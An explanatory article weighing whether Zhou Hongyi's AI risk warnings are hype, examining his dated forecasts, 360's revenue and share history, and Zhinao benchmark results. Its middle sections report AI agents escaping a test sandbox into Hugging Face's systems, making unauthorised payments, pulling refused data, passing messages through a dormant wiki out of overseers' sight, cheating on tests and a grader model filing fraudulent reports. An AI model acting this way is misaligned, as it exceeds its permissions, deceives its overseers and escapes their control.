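# Are Zhou Hongyi's AI risk warnings hype? The criticisms and the evidence

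## What has Zhou Hongyi warned about, and have the warnings held up?

Zhou Hongyi is the founder and chairman of 360 Security Technology, a Chinese cybersecurity company also known as Qihoo 360. The company is based in Beijing and listed in Shanghai (Yicai Global, 2023). Zhou sits on the 14th National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, China's national political advisory body. Jiemian's *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech* reports that, before the annual political sessions of 2023, he proposed open-source AI projects and closer ties between technology companies and scientific institutions. Since then he has warned that AI may threaten people, escape human control and transform cyberattacks. Critics and sceptical reporters see hype in these warnings or in the product claims that come with them.

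A large model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text or other data. An agent is a large model connected to tools, so that it can carry out tasks, such as sending an email or running a program, as well as answer questions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental work, but Zhou uses the term more loosely. In *周鸿祎谈AI*, an interview that the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 published in October 2026, Zhou counts AI as AGI if it can roughly outdo an ordinary person once it has agents attached, and takes this to be what American companies mean when they announce that AGI has arrived.

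The word "hype" covers two complaints: that Zhou exaggerates the danger, and that he talks about it to sell 360's products. He could be right about the danger even if he is using it to sell products. Events can settle only the complaint about exaggeration, and by December 2026 there were nearly four years of events to compare with his warnings.

### A forecast with a date

On 23 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zhou predicted that the chatbot would probably develop a self-awareness that threatens the human race in two to three years. Shi (2023), in *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*, relayed the remark from another Chinese outlet, The Paper, so the English wording is third-hand. Zhou's reported reasoning was thin. He argued that hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, would give ChatGPT capabilities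 that its designers could not predict. He also made the more modest point that hackers had already used ChatGPT to write phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money.

A few weeks after Zhou's February forecast, Elon Musk and a group of AI experts called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Zhou still said the work should go on, according to Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). In an undated interview, uSMART's *人工智能革命才剛剛開始!周鴻禕聊AI*, he called the chance of AI controlling or enslaving people very small for the time being, and the whole matter relatively remote. That view is hard to reconcile with his February forecast.

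By October 2023, Zhou no longer gave a date. Speaking at a computer security conference, he sorted the risks of large models by when he expected them to arise, Sina reported. The short-term risks were faults in the models themselves, such as insecure data and harmful output. In the medium term, he expected people to misuse the models, above all for fraud with swapped faces and cloned voices. He now placed the danger to human survival in the long term, when a more powerful AI arrived.

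The original forecast failed as a dated prediction. Its window ran from February 2025 to February 2026, and no self-aware chatbot was threatening mankind when it closed. There is no accepted test for self-awareness in a machine, so nobody can prove that ChatGPT lacks it, but nobody has produced good evidence that ChatGPT has it either.

Zhou got the timing wrong as well as the cause. AI systems did begin to do alarming things in 2026, but most of the incidents that OpenAI has published date from May or June, after the window, and none of them threatens humanity. His phishing remark has held up much better, though it described something that hackers were already doing.

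### The duller warnings of 2025

In 2025 Zhou talked mostly about risks inside organisations that install AI. Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025) reports three worries he raised in March. Models hallucinate, or produce fluent falsehoods, which could mislead people who make policy or interpret law. A model connected to an internal knowledge base, the store of documents it draws on, could disclose confidential material to unauthorised people. Attackers could also target agents connected to a company's systems, with results ranging from harmful emails to a halted production line. *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (古, 2025) reports that Zhou added at a forum in Tianjin in May that an agent might do such damage without an attacker if it hallucinated.

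This is not alarmist. Zhou even defended hallucination as something that comes with imagination and is useful for inventing new drug molecules, and he asked regulators to be lenient with companies whose models make ordinary mistakes.

These warnings are also hard to prove wrong, because each is about something that could happen. Fabrication has persisted. The six cases OpenAI published in September 2026 included made-up data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The warning about agents has held up best, although the best-documented incidents of 2026 involve data, money and access to computers rather than stopped factories. Most of these incidents also differ from the danger Zhou stressed in March 2025, because no outsider had manipulated the agent.

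### The claim that loss of control is certain

Zhou's warnings grew stronger again in the summer of 2026. At the World AI Conference in July, he said that AI was moving from large models to agents and that the risks were growing with it, according to 界面's *周鸿祎：AI竞争进入拼落地、拼安全阶段* (2026). A week later, he could point to an incident in which an OpenAI agent had broken out of an isolated test environment and intruded into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 凤凰网科技's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI智能体逃逸事故* (2026), he called the incident a watershed and rated the risks of agents ten times as serious as those of models, a figure with no stated basis.

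Then came the October interview, in which Zhou told 钛媒体 that loss of control is certain and unavoidable. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Zhou offered four grounds:

1. Large models have become agents. A model that goes wrong on its own writes nonsense, whereas an agent can press buttons, and through its links to companies, governments and factories it can act on the physical world.
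2. AI now finds vulnerabilities, the software flaws that an attacker needs, faster and better than people do, and cheaply. Zhou's example is Mythos, a restricted-access model from the American company Anthropic.
3. Developers can distil the experience of human hackers into agents. A hacker who scores 100 points is rare, Zhou said, but an AI hacker who scores 80 can be copied a thousand times and never sleeps.
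4. AI is starting to improve itself. People cannot wipe out viruses because viruses evolve, and an AI that evolves may outrun human understanding in the same way.

The four grounds do not support the word "certain". They are reasons to think that an AI system could do great damage, and Zhou himself said that together they show destructive power, not harm. The fourth is also weakly supported in his own argument. He conceded that self-improvement has no mature method yet and relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their internal work, minutes after accusing American AI companies of adding some exaggeration to their safety stories.

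Zhou based his case for inevitability on a separate argument about training. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. Zhou reasoned that an agent is useless without a goal, and that a strong enough goal overrides the moral training added on top. He concluded that every model trained today tends to pursue its goal by any means, and that one step in a ten-step task may go against human interests. He said that in 360's internal tests, an agent that came across stored answers always went for them first, and that OpenClaw, a popular agent platform, had probed firewalls and tried to manipulate databases once inside a company network. Both accounts come from 360 alone.

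In October Zhou said it was a misunderstanding, already proven wrong, to think that a machine without consciousness will not harm people. In July he had corrected those who took the Hugging Face intrusion for an AI awakening, describing it as a loss of control driven by a goal, without malice. In 2023, however, the danger he described was that ChatGPT would become self-aware. The two positions are compatible, since a self-aware machine might also be dangerous, but the later one identifies a different source of danger. It is also the better position, because people can check it against what agents do. It still includes a grander fear, which Zhou illustrated by retelling a science-fiction story in which an AI ordered to make ballpoint pens runs out of materials and decides that humans are competing with it for them.

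### What agents have done

OpenAI has no stake in 360's success, and its disclosures support much of what Zhou says about goals. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, the earliest from January. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused it. Another made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had never given it. In both cases the model's written reasoning questioned whether the act was ethical or permitted, but the model went ahead. This closely resembles what Zhou describes, where moral training gives way under a strong goal.

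Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a nearly dormant German programming wiki as a private message board. In the most recent of the 19 cases, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. That is a problem for proposals, including Zhou's, to have AI systems monitor other AI systems.

The problem extends beyond one company. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an independent evaluator's catalogue, lists more than 100 solutions that its compilers judged to be cheating, plus 24 incidents from public documents, most of which they believe happened in real use. They left out tests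 designed to provoke misbehaviour. These counts show that the behaviour occurs in models from several developers. They don't give its rate, and they don't establish Zhou's claim, which covers every model trained today.

Zhou suspects that the companies are showing off. He joked that an AI company is now embarrassed to claim AGI unless it can report that its model has escaped control or hacked something. This suspicion doesn't fit OpenAI well, because a company that wanted to advertise how dangerous its models are would have disclosed incidents sooner. Most of the published cases came to light months after they happened. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of the US Congress wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and according to one of them, Pat Ryan, the company refused to answer.

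There is a more serious disagreement over the cause. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, has also traced the Hugging Face intrusion to training, but specifically to scoring programs that miss a cheat and reward it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. If Bengio is right, better scoring should reduce the problem, and OpenAI says it has improved its grading since. Zhou holds that the problem comes from having goals at all and is philosophically unavoidable. The published cases fit either account, but they show that nobody has solved the problem yet. OpenAI said in September that the industry had not solved alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

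### Cyberattacks

The strongest evidence on Zhou's second and third grounds is recent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range simulating a small, weakly defended company. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest range, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

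| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, which also reports that the fastest run cost about $50 and that the range took five months to design, build and secure. At the median cost, a thousand runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would total roughly $168,000. These prices make Zhou's thousand tireless hackers look less fanciful.

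However, the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team cautions in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions the public uses. No security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The test is good evidence that AI can find its own way through a well-built network, but it provides little evidence about what happens when someone is defending that network.

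The best source on real-world attacks is Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose account changed over the autumn. In September, attacks had not risen to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. On 3 November the centre's head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, though experts had still seen no matching increase in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the centre said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. So the direction of Zhou's cyber warnings is right. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and to let them work at greater scale.

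Zhou has made two stronger claims. At a public security forum in September 2026, he said that AI had made the search for vulnerabilities a hundred times faster at a thousandth of the cost. The source, 财经网's *周鸿祎亮相全球公共安全合作论坛* (2026), is labelled as company publicity and gives no measurement behind either number. In October he said that people will be unable to withstand automated attacks and that the traditional approach to network security no longer works. The NCSC says nearly the opposite in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency finds that none of the weaknesses under attack are new, and that AI mainly leaves less room for error to organisations that neglect the basics. On that reading, the old defences still work where people use them. The agency's view could become outdated quickly, given how much the models advanced between April and December,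 but at the end of 2026 it rested on actual incidents and Zhou's did not.

### What "certain" amounts to

Zhou's interviewer, Liu Xiangming, noted that Zhou seemed to mean something different by "loss of control" than American companies do when they talk about attacks and harm to humanity. Zhou agreed that his meaning was slightly different. It includes an agent peeking at the answers to a test.

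Under a definition that wide, some loss of control is almost certain, because companies now run enormous numbers of agents. If an agent oversteps its instructions on one task in 100,000, and tasks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one overstep in a million tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 99.995 percent. (The rate is invented for illustration, but any rate above zero gives the same result if there are enough tasks.) Loss of control in Zhou's sense had already happened many times before he gave the interview. The calculation doesn't measure how serious an overstep would be, which could range from a fudged test score to a wrecked power station.

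Zhou knows this, and said the open question is how much harm follows. He compared an escaped pet mouse, which is merely lost, with an escaped tiger, which endangers its owner. Asked in effect which of the two we have, he thought that today's failures would probably not have very severe results, and that many of the American stories were less uncanny than the companies made them sound. The headline claim is much more frightening than his underlying view, which many security researchers would agree with.

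Zhou said many of today's stories could come true in two or three years if self-improvement turns out to be powerful and AI overtakes hackers with an IQ of 120 or 130. He gave the same interval in February 2023, but without conditions.

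## Do the warnings serve 360's business, and who says so?

Zhou has a motive to exaggerate AI's dangers because 360 sells protection against many of those he describes. He has often presented a danger and the product in the same speech, but that doesn't prove he exaggerates. Someone who ran a security company and sincerely feared AI would also build defences and talk about them.

### Warnings and products

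In the October 2023 speech where Zhou sorted AI risks into short, medium and long term, he also presented the details of 360's security package for large models, according to Sina. The package addressed the short-term risks, which he called the most urgent. A small specialised model would train and monitor the large one, and an agent framework would limit what the large one could do. 360 offered this to partners and customers as a "security butler", with functions such as data security and content filtering. Those functions would not help much against the long-term danger to human survival.

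Zhou's slogan "using models to govern models", meaning that one AI system should guard against the failures of another, is both policy advice and a description of what 360 sells. In April 2025, 三六零's *2024年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案的年度评估报告* (2025), a filing under 360's Chinese name, stated to investors that the company had built its security model on this principle. Zhou used the slogan at the Tianjin forum a month later. 古's report of the speech goes straight from the principle to 360's own model, which it credits to 30 billion yuan of technical investment over ten years.

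Zhou has also taken the idea to the state. In March 2024 he said he would propose that China regulate AI security, according to a China Daily article in 360's *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*, a post on the company's forum. He later told the state broadcaster CGTN that, as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek spread, "we" had suggested that the country use a security model to prevent risks. The remark appears in *Zhou Hongyi on AI safety*, an entry on CEOInterviews, a website that collects executives' statements. According to another entry, *Zhou Hongyi on business model*, in 2025 and 2026 he called for AI that simulates attacks on company networks to find their weak points, and promoted agents as the way to bring AI into industry. 360's products include a "swarm" of security agents.

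As a member of a national advisory body, Zhou was recommending to the state a kind of product his company makes. This is the clearest conflict of interest in the story. Everyone involved would have known who he was, and the advice may have been good, but 360 stood to gain if the government followed it.

The quickest step from warning to product came in March 2026. On 11 March, Zhou posted a video about OpenClaw, an agent platform he later accused of probing firewalls. GMT8 Press' *Zhou Hongyi calls for vigilance against the naked running of lobster assets* (2026) reports his figures of nearly 150,000 exposed installations worldwide, more than 40 percent of them in China. ("Lobster" is the platform's Chinese nickname.) Within days, 360 had released its own assistant, 360 Security Claw, built on OpenClaw. According to OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based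 Product* (2026), 360 had mistakenly included a private key, the secret a server uses to prove its identity, in the installation package. Anyone who held the key could have intercepted and altered users' communications.

If anything, the blunder supports Zhou's point that people were installing agents faster than they could secure them, although his own company had now made the same mistake. 360 had also done some real work on the problem. *周鸿祎*, an archive on Zhou at the Chinese technology outlet DoNews, lists a 22 March 2026 headline about OpenClaw's founder confirming a vulnerability that 360 had found.

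By June, 360 was combining the warning with a product launch. In 财经网's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), which the site labels as company publicity, Zhou says the security industry's old remedies have failed and forecasts a period of frequent attacks on China's critical infrastructure. He argues that China therefore needs its own Mythos. 360 launched Tulongfeng, its system for finding vulnerabilities, at the same conference, which its security centre had co-founded in 2013.

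### Where 360's money comes from

A reader of Zhou's speeches might suppose that 360 lives mainly on security. In fact it lives mainly on advertising, which it sells through its browser, search engine and free security software. Its revenue in 2025 was 8.69 billion yuan, divided as follows:

| Business | Revenue in 2025 (billion yuan) | Share of total | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet advertising and services | 4.39 | 51% | +5% |
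| Internet value-added services | 1.95 | 22% | +41% |
| Security and other | 1.45 | 17% | +12% |
| Smart hardware | 0.80 | 9% | −21% |

These four lines cover nearly all of 360's revenue, and AI has no line of its own. The broker's analyst 连天龙 (2026), in *AI赋能全业务布局，安全龙头迎成长新拐点*, places paid AI services under value-added services and describes their growth as rapid, but that line also includes income from other sources, such as games and subscriptions. 360 also uses its models to sell and target advertising. It is therefore unclear how much AI earns for the company, and the 22 percent for value-added services does not measure AI revenue.

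Security brings in at most a sixth of 360's revenue, which weakens the simplest version of the charge, that the company depends on frightened customers. But a company also has a motive to promote the businesses it hopes to grow. 360 lost money in 2023 and 2024, and its 2025 profit of 263 million yuan falls to 35 million without one-off items. In October 2026, Zhou told 钛媒体 that 360 would not compete in base models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, and would focus on agent platforms and AI security instead. That strategy would benefit if the public believed agents were both indispensable and dangerous.

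So far, there is little sign that the warnings have brought 360 a surge in sales. 三六零's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026) covers July to September, the first full quarter after the Tulongfeng launch. Revenue fell 3.9 percent from a year earlier, to 2.15 billion yuan, and net profit fell by about a third, which the company blamed mainly on weaker returns from associated companies. Contract liabilities, roughly the money customers have paid for work not yet delivered, were only 3.9 percent higher than at the end of 2025. A rise in security sales could be hidden by a fall elsewhere, though, and a gain could still appear in the fourth quarter, which was 360's largest in 2025.

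Zhou also has an interest as a shareholder. He directly owns 5.35 percent of 360, or about 375 million shares, so a one-yuan rise in the share price adds about 375 million yuan to the value of his holding. He also controls the votes on the 46.37 percent held by Tianjin Qixin Zhicheng, a holding company in liquidation, which gives him just over half of all votes.

The filings don't show that Zhou profited from his recent warnings by selling shares. His direct holding did not change in 2025 or in the first nine months of 2026. Qixin Zhicheng held 47.10 percent in March 2026 and about 51 million fewer shares by September. It may not have sold them, because a company in liquidation can also pass shares to its own owners. These figures don't cover 2023, when talk about AI raised the share price far more than it has since.

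### The share surge of 2023

On 7 February 2023, 360 told investors on an online question-and-answer platform that it planned to launch a demonstration product similar to ChatGPT as soon as possible. Its shares rose 10 percent that day, the most the exchange allows, and closed at 8.02 yuan. But Dou (2023) reports in *Chinese Internet Security Giant 360 Soars on Plan to Launch ChatGPT-Like Bot* that 360 also said its technology was for internal use only and was far behind OpenAI's.

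Regulators then asked 360 to explain itself. The Reuters journalists Shen and Goh reported its answer two days later in *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy*. 360 said that the technology was at an early stage, that it could not say when it would be able to market such a product or how well one would work, and that investors should be cautious. The same day, the state-backed Securities Times warned on its front page about people who speculate on "fake concepts" and lure others into pump-and-dump schemes, in which insiders talk up a share and then sell it. The editorial was about fashionable technology shares in general, and Shen and Goh do not report that it accused 360 of such a scheme.

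Zhou's forecast that ChatGPT might threaten humanity came two weeks later, while investors were still eager to buy stocks linked to the chatbot. Claiming that the technology could become self-aware makes it sound powerful as well as dangerous, which could help a company about to demonstrate its own version. But Zhou was talking about OpenAI's product, and the timing isn't enough to show that he was thinking about 360's share price.

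Zhou demonstrated 360's chatbot on 29 March. He stressed that it was only a prototype, shown to satisfy the audience's curiosity. According to Yicai Global, the shares hit the 10 percent limit again the next day before closing up 2.4 percent at 16.85 yuan. They had more than doubled in under two months because of a product that customers couldn't yet buy. Meanwhile, the company expected a loss of 2.5 billion yuan for 2022.

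The surge soon drew official criticism. On 9 April, 360 announced that business clients would begin testing its Zhinao models a week later. On 10 April, the official Economic Daily, also addressing the sector as a whole, warned that ChatGPT-related shares showed signs of a bubble, with prices as high as 136 times earnings across the sector. It said hype could not be ruled out and urged the authorities to crack down on hyped concepts and share manipulation. Yuan (2023), in *Chinese leading AI companies iFlytek and 360 see their stocks tumble*, names 360 among the companies whose shares fell that day.

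Investors who bought at the end of March 2023 and held on did poorly. Stock Analysis' *360 Security Technology Income Statement* gives a price of 9.37 yuan on 18 June 2026, about 44 percent lower. The expected growth did not arrive either. Revenue fell in 2023 and 2024, and despite a recovery in 2025 it remained below the 9.52 billion yuan of 2022. The episode is good evidence that investors overrated 360's AI prospects. It is weaker evidence that Zhou misled them, because 360 had twice disclosed how little it had. The episode also involved hype about a product, whereas people suspect Zhou's warnings of exaggerating AI's risks.

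### Who makes the accusation

It is easy to argue from all this that Zhou spreads fear of AI to sell 360's products, but few named critics have made that charge directly. The Chinese technology commentary outlet Hangtongshe (航通社) came closest when it wrote in June 2026 that 360's agent products have to play the security card. That remark is about how 360 must set its agents apart from competitors', and it would be true even if all of Zhou's warnings were accurate.

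Sharper attacks have had other targets. In August 2024, Li Pengcheng, a former marketing chief of the carmaker Avatr, said it was absurd for someone like Zhou to review cars, a hobby that Zhou had turned into online content. The jibe, which DoNews carried in a headline, was about Zhou as an internet celebrity, not AI. The two state newspapers had criticized speculation in AI shares. These criticisms do not show that China regards Zhou's AI warnings as hype.

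However, it is fair to criticize Zhou as a publicist, partly because he pledged in June 2025 to replace 360's marketing department with AI. A boss who says that AI can do the work of an entire department is also advertising AI agents, which 360 sells. But 杨亮 (2026), in *周鸿祎：AI不能完全取代人*, reports that Zhou told journalists on 24 June 2026 that he did not agree that AI would fully replace employees. He said that agents cannot go to work by themselves, and that people still have to judge their results and clean up after their mistakes. He expects the employees who lose out to be those who don't know how to use AI.

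360's accounts show a more modest change than the pledge. Selling expenses fell 28 percent, to 582 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026 from 804 million a year earlier. In explaining its improved profit for the first nine months, the company attributes lower selling costs to a change in promotion strategy and better use of resources, and doesn't mention AI. In August 2026, Zhou sent all staff a letter making three AI achievements part of managers' annual appraisals, so 360 was still pushing its people to use AI and plainly hadn't replaced them all. AI may have contributed to the savings, but they don't show that it replaced the marketing department.

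### Zhou's answers

Zhou admits that he seeks attention for commercial reasons. "In the end a company has to sell products and promote itself," he told the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao, according to the English rendering by CEOInterviews. They were discussing short video, and Zhou's point was that a company has to follow its users there. The DoNews headlines date the conversation to September 2025 and describe its subject as bosses who become internet celebrities. Zhou argued for building an audience to help sell products later, but worried that the attention could turn against him. His commercial motive is worth knowing when he says something startling, but he has not admitted that he exaggerates the danger of AI.

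In CEOInterviews' *Zhou Hongyi on market bubbles*, from the same conversation, he also concedes that bubbles exist on a large scale, but defends them for attracting talent and capital. He argues that even if many companies fail, the money creates jobs and useful intermediate products. This is a reasonable argument about the economy as a whole, but it does little for an investor who bought 360 shares at 16.85 yuan.

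Zhou's most developed remarks about motive concern why American AI companies publicise their own safety failures. In the October 2026 interview with 钛媒体, he said that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in use, and that the Americans had responded with announcements about self-improving AI, then about AGI, and then about their own models' misbehaviour. He saw two purposes besides publicity. The first was to encourage strict regulation, which he said would keep latecomers from catching up, much as members of the nuclear club became keen on non-proliferation. The second was to cause alarm that might persuade Washington to tighten sanctions on China and slow its open models. He still maintained that loss of control was not a lie and that the publicity revealed some real progress.

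Zhou reports that some people in China go further and call the alarm about AI safety America's "Star Wars 2.0", a trap that China should ignore while it presses ahead. The name refers to the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which is often said to have drawn the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. A more extreme version holds that American companies have spent more on AI than they can earn back and want to blame safety concerns for the shortfall. Zhou thought the trap theory had some merit but was one-sided. The theory is awkward for him anyway, because it implies that the head of a Chinese security company who repeats the alarm is helping an American trick succeed.

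### Turning the argument on 360

Zhou's allegations against the American companies apply to 360 with few changes, and the one about publicity is the easier to show. In the same interview, he made two claims that suit a security company like 360. He said that AI companies used to prove their progress by having models write programs and now prove it by having them find vulnerabilities, which in his view shows that security firms are technically a notch above ordinary programmers. He also said he had expected energy to be AI's ultimate limit, but it had turned out to be security.

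The other half, about restraining rivals, fits 360 less well. Zhou champions open models and has asked regulators for leniency, neither of which would help 360 shut out competitors. The exception is OpenClaw, which he described in October as a toy that geeks had made for themselves. He said that keeping it inside a company was more frightening than a virus infection. He was explaining why 360 had not used OpenClaw's design for Nami Work, an office agent it sells. But in March, 360 had built Security Claw on OpenClaw. The company could answer that Security Claw adds the controls OpenClaw lacks, though customers might want to see those controls tested.

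Zhou's business motive is a reason to check his warnings, but it doesn't refute them. The claims that most need checking are those that rest on Zhou's or 360's word alone, such as the results of 360's internal tests and the multipliers Zhou uses to describe the danger.

The match between Zhou's warnings and 360's products is also weaker evidence of a sales motive than it may seem. He warned about models when 360 was selling protection for models, about agents when it was selling protection for agents, and about automated vulnerability-hunting on the day it launched a tool that does it. A salesman would do this, but a sincere and well-informed engineer would have changed subject at about the same times, because the technology moved through the same stages in the same years. Warnings that reduced 360's sales would better distinguish the two. Zhou has come close to giving one once or twice.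 For example, he advised companies to train their staff first, start with personal tools and wait three to six months before turning to agents that run whole workflows, although the personal tool he had in mind was 360's own Nami Work.

By November 2026, brokers were citing 360's AI security work to justify a premium on its shares. 中财网's *三六零费用管控见效* (2026) summarises research notes that point to Tulongfeng's test results and the scarcity of companies combining AI with security.

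## Did 360 Zhinao perform as Zhou claimed?

Zhou's first public claims for 360's chatbot were modest, and its early performance matched them. In March 2023 he showed a prototype, which he was careful not to call a release, and it often answered wrongly. For example, it said Lionel Messi had scored 100 goals for Argentina, when the correct number was 102, Yicai Global reported. Zhou estimated that Chinese models were two to three years behind GPT-4, but he saw no technical barrier they could not overcome.

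Zhou was still fairly modest at the end of May. In 环球网's *360周鸿祎:AI的发展是必然趋势,要充分掌握大模型的核心技术* (2023), he admitted that Zhinao differed little from other large models. He said it was distinguished by the quality of 360's selected training data and by a link to 360's search engine, which could check and correct the model's answers.

### The GPT-3.5 claim

Two weeks later, on 13 June, 360 launched Zhinao 4.0, which handled text, pictures, speech and video, and Zhou took back his statement that ChatGPT was two years ahead. Lv (2023), in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*, quotes him as saying that Chinese models were "already on a par with GPT-3.5", the model behind the original ChatGPT, and were chasing GPT-4 "at a rate beyond imagination". Li Biao, reporting for Jiemian, gives a weaker version of the claim, that Chinese models had caught up with GPT-3.5 in many aspects.

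In both versions Zhou was talking about Chinese models as a group. But he said it while launching Zhinao, and his audience could easily have taken it as a claim about that model.

An independent test soon followed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SuperCLUE*, put 600 open-ended questions in Chinese to 11 models, including Zhinao 4.0, which they call 360 Brain. Half of the questions were follow-ups that tested whether a model could keep up a conversation. For each question GPT-4 compared the model's answer with ChatGPT's and picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers also set multiple-choice questions. The eight Chinese models scored as follows:

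| Model | Won or tied against ChatGPT (%) | Multiple choice (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 57.9 | 60.7 |
| Wenxin Yiyan (Baidu) | 50.5 | 56.7 |
| SparkDesk (iFlytek) | 48.9 | 55.7 |
| ChatGLM-130B | 42.5 | 57.2 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 36.5 | 57.7 |
| 360 Zhinao 4.0 | 23.9 | 56.4 |
| Ziya-13B | 22.0 | 56.7 |
| MOSS | 21.1 | 41.0 |

A model as good as ChatGPT should score at least 50 in the first column, because ties count in its favour. Zhinao lost about three-quarters of its comparisons. Zhou's claim was therefore roughly right about the best Chinese models, but not about Zhinao.

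The multiple-choice column shows almost none of this. Seven of the eight models scored between 55 and 61 percent, and a company could have cited that result as evidence that its model was level with the leaders. Xu and colleagues concluded that multiple-choice questions alone aren't enough to distinguish such models.

Zhinao won or tied 43 percent of the questions on logic and reasoning, more than MiniMax did, but only 14 percent of the single-turn questions on safety, even though 360 is a security company. The safety figure is rough because there were only about 30 of those questions.

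GPT-4 may also have favoured ChatGPT, since OpenAI makes both, but that would have lowered every Chinese model's score and doesn't explain why Zhinao did so much worse than MiniMax. Human raters who judged a sample of the answers broadly agreed with GPT-4.

### The "first tier" report

A more favourable assessment came in August 2023, when the *AI Large Model Experience Report 2.0* put Zhinao in the first tier of Chinese models. According to 中国网's *《人工智能大模型体验报告2.0》发布* (2023), the test had 500 questions on basic ability, IQ, emotional intelligence and usefulness at work, and experts from a Peking University institute and elsewhere took part. The article doesn't name the publisher, give any scores or explain how the answers were marked. It says the report praised one answer, about a diner in Shanxi who washed bowls with vinegar, for its real-time search. That ability depends at least as much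 on 360's search engine as on its model.

Nothing in the article shows that 360 was involved in the test, but much of it reads like 360's sales material. It notes that 360 leads the large-model group of China's national AI standards effort and helps draft the national standard for testing such models. It also claims, again without giving scores, that Zhinao had come first among Chinese models in several third-party tests. Other tests may have ranked it first, but Xu and colleagues had placed it sixth of eight a month earlier.

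### The small models

Since 2024, 360 has published three generations of Zhinao models with 7 billion parameters each, along with detailed test results. 360 ran most of the tests itself using OpenCompass, a public toolkit, so outsiders can repeat them. The chatbot of June 2023 was a different, larger model with tens of billions of parameters, so these results don't show the best that 360 could do.

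The 360Zhinao Team's *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes the first generation, which the team trained from scratch on 3.4 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Among 15 models of similar size, it came first on C-Eval and MMLU, which are large sets of exam questions in Chinese and English, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its average across all the tests was third, behind ChatGLM3-6B and InternLM2-7B. On LongBench, another benchmark, a version for long documents narrowly got the best score of any model under 10 billion parameters. This is respectable work, and the team was frank about some of its limits, reporting that training on human preferences improved general performance only a little, and less than OpenAI had reported.

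The second generation, from November 2024, came third of seven overall. It did have the best average on Chinese tests, as 360 pointed out on its Hugging Face page, but its lead over Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was 71.74 to 71.58. 360 also places the long-document versions in the "top tier", but in the table underneath, GLM4-9B beats them on all five tests, and InternLM2.5-7B beats them on four and ties on the other.

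In 2025 the third generation finally took first place, averaging 74.83 against 73.11 for GLM4-9B, according to *探索 360 智脑3*, a post on the Chinese programmers' site CSDN. However, 360 compared the new model with the same six outside models as in November 2024, and their scores hadn't changed.

Even an undisputed first place in this size class would be little evidence of how Zhinao compares with the most advanced models. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as Zhinao. When 360's own researchers trained three versions of a DeepSeek model on the same 3,000 extra problems, the larger versions scored higher on a hard mathematics contest: 59.1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version, 72.3 percent for the 14-billion and 78.1 percent for the 32-billion. A small model can still be the right choice for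 a company that wants one that is inexpensive to run on its own machines.

Few people seem to have made that choice with Zhinao. In June 2026, the Hugging Face page for the second-generation base model showed 10 downloads in the previous month. That count understates the model's use, since the model was a year and a half old and 360 also offers it elsewhere, but it is still very low.

### Light-R1

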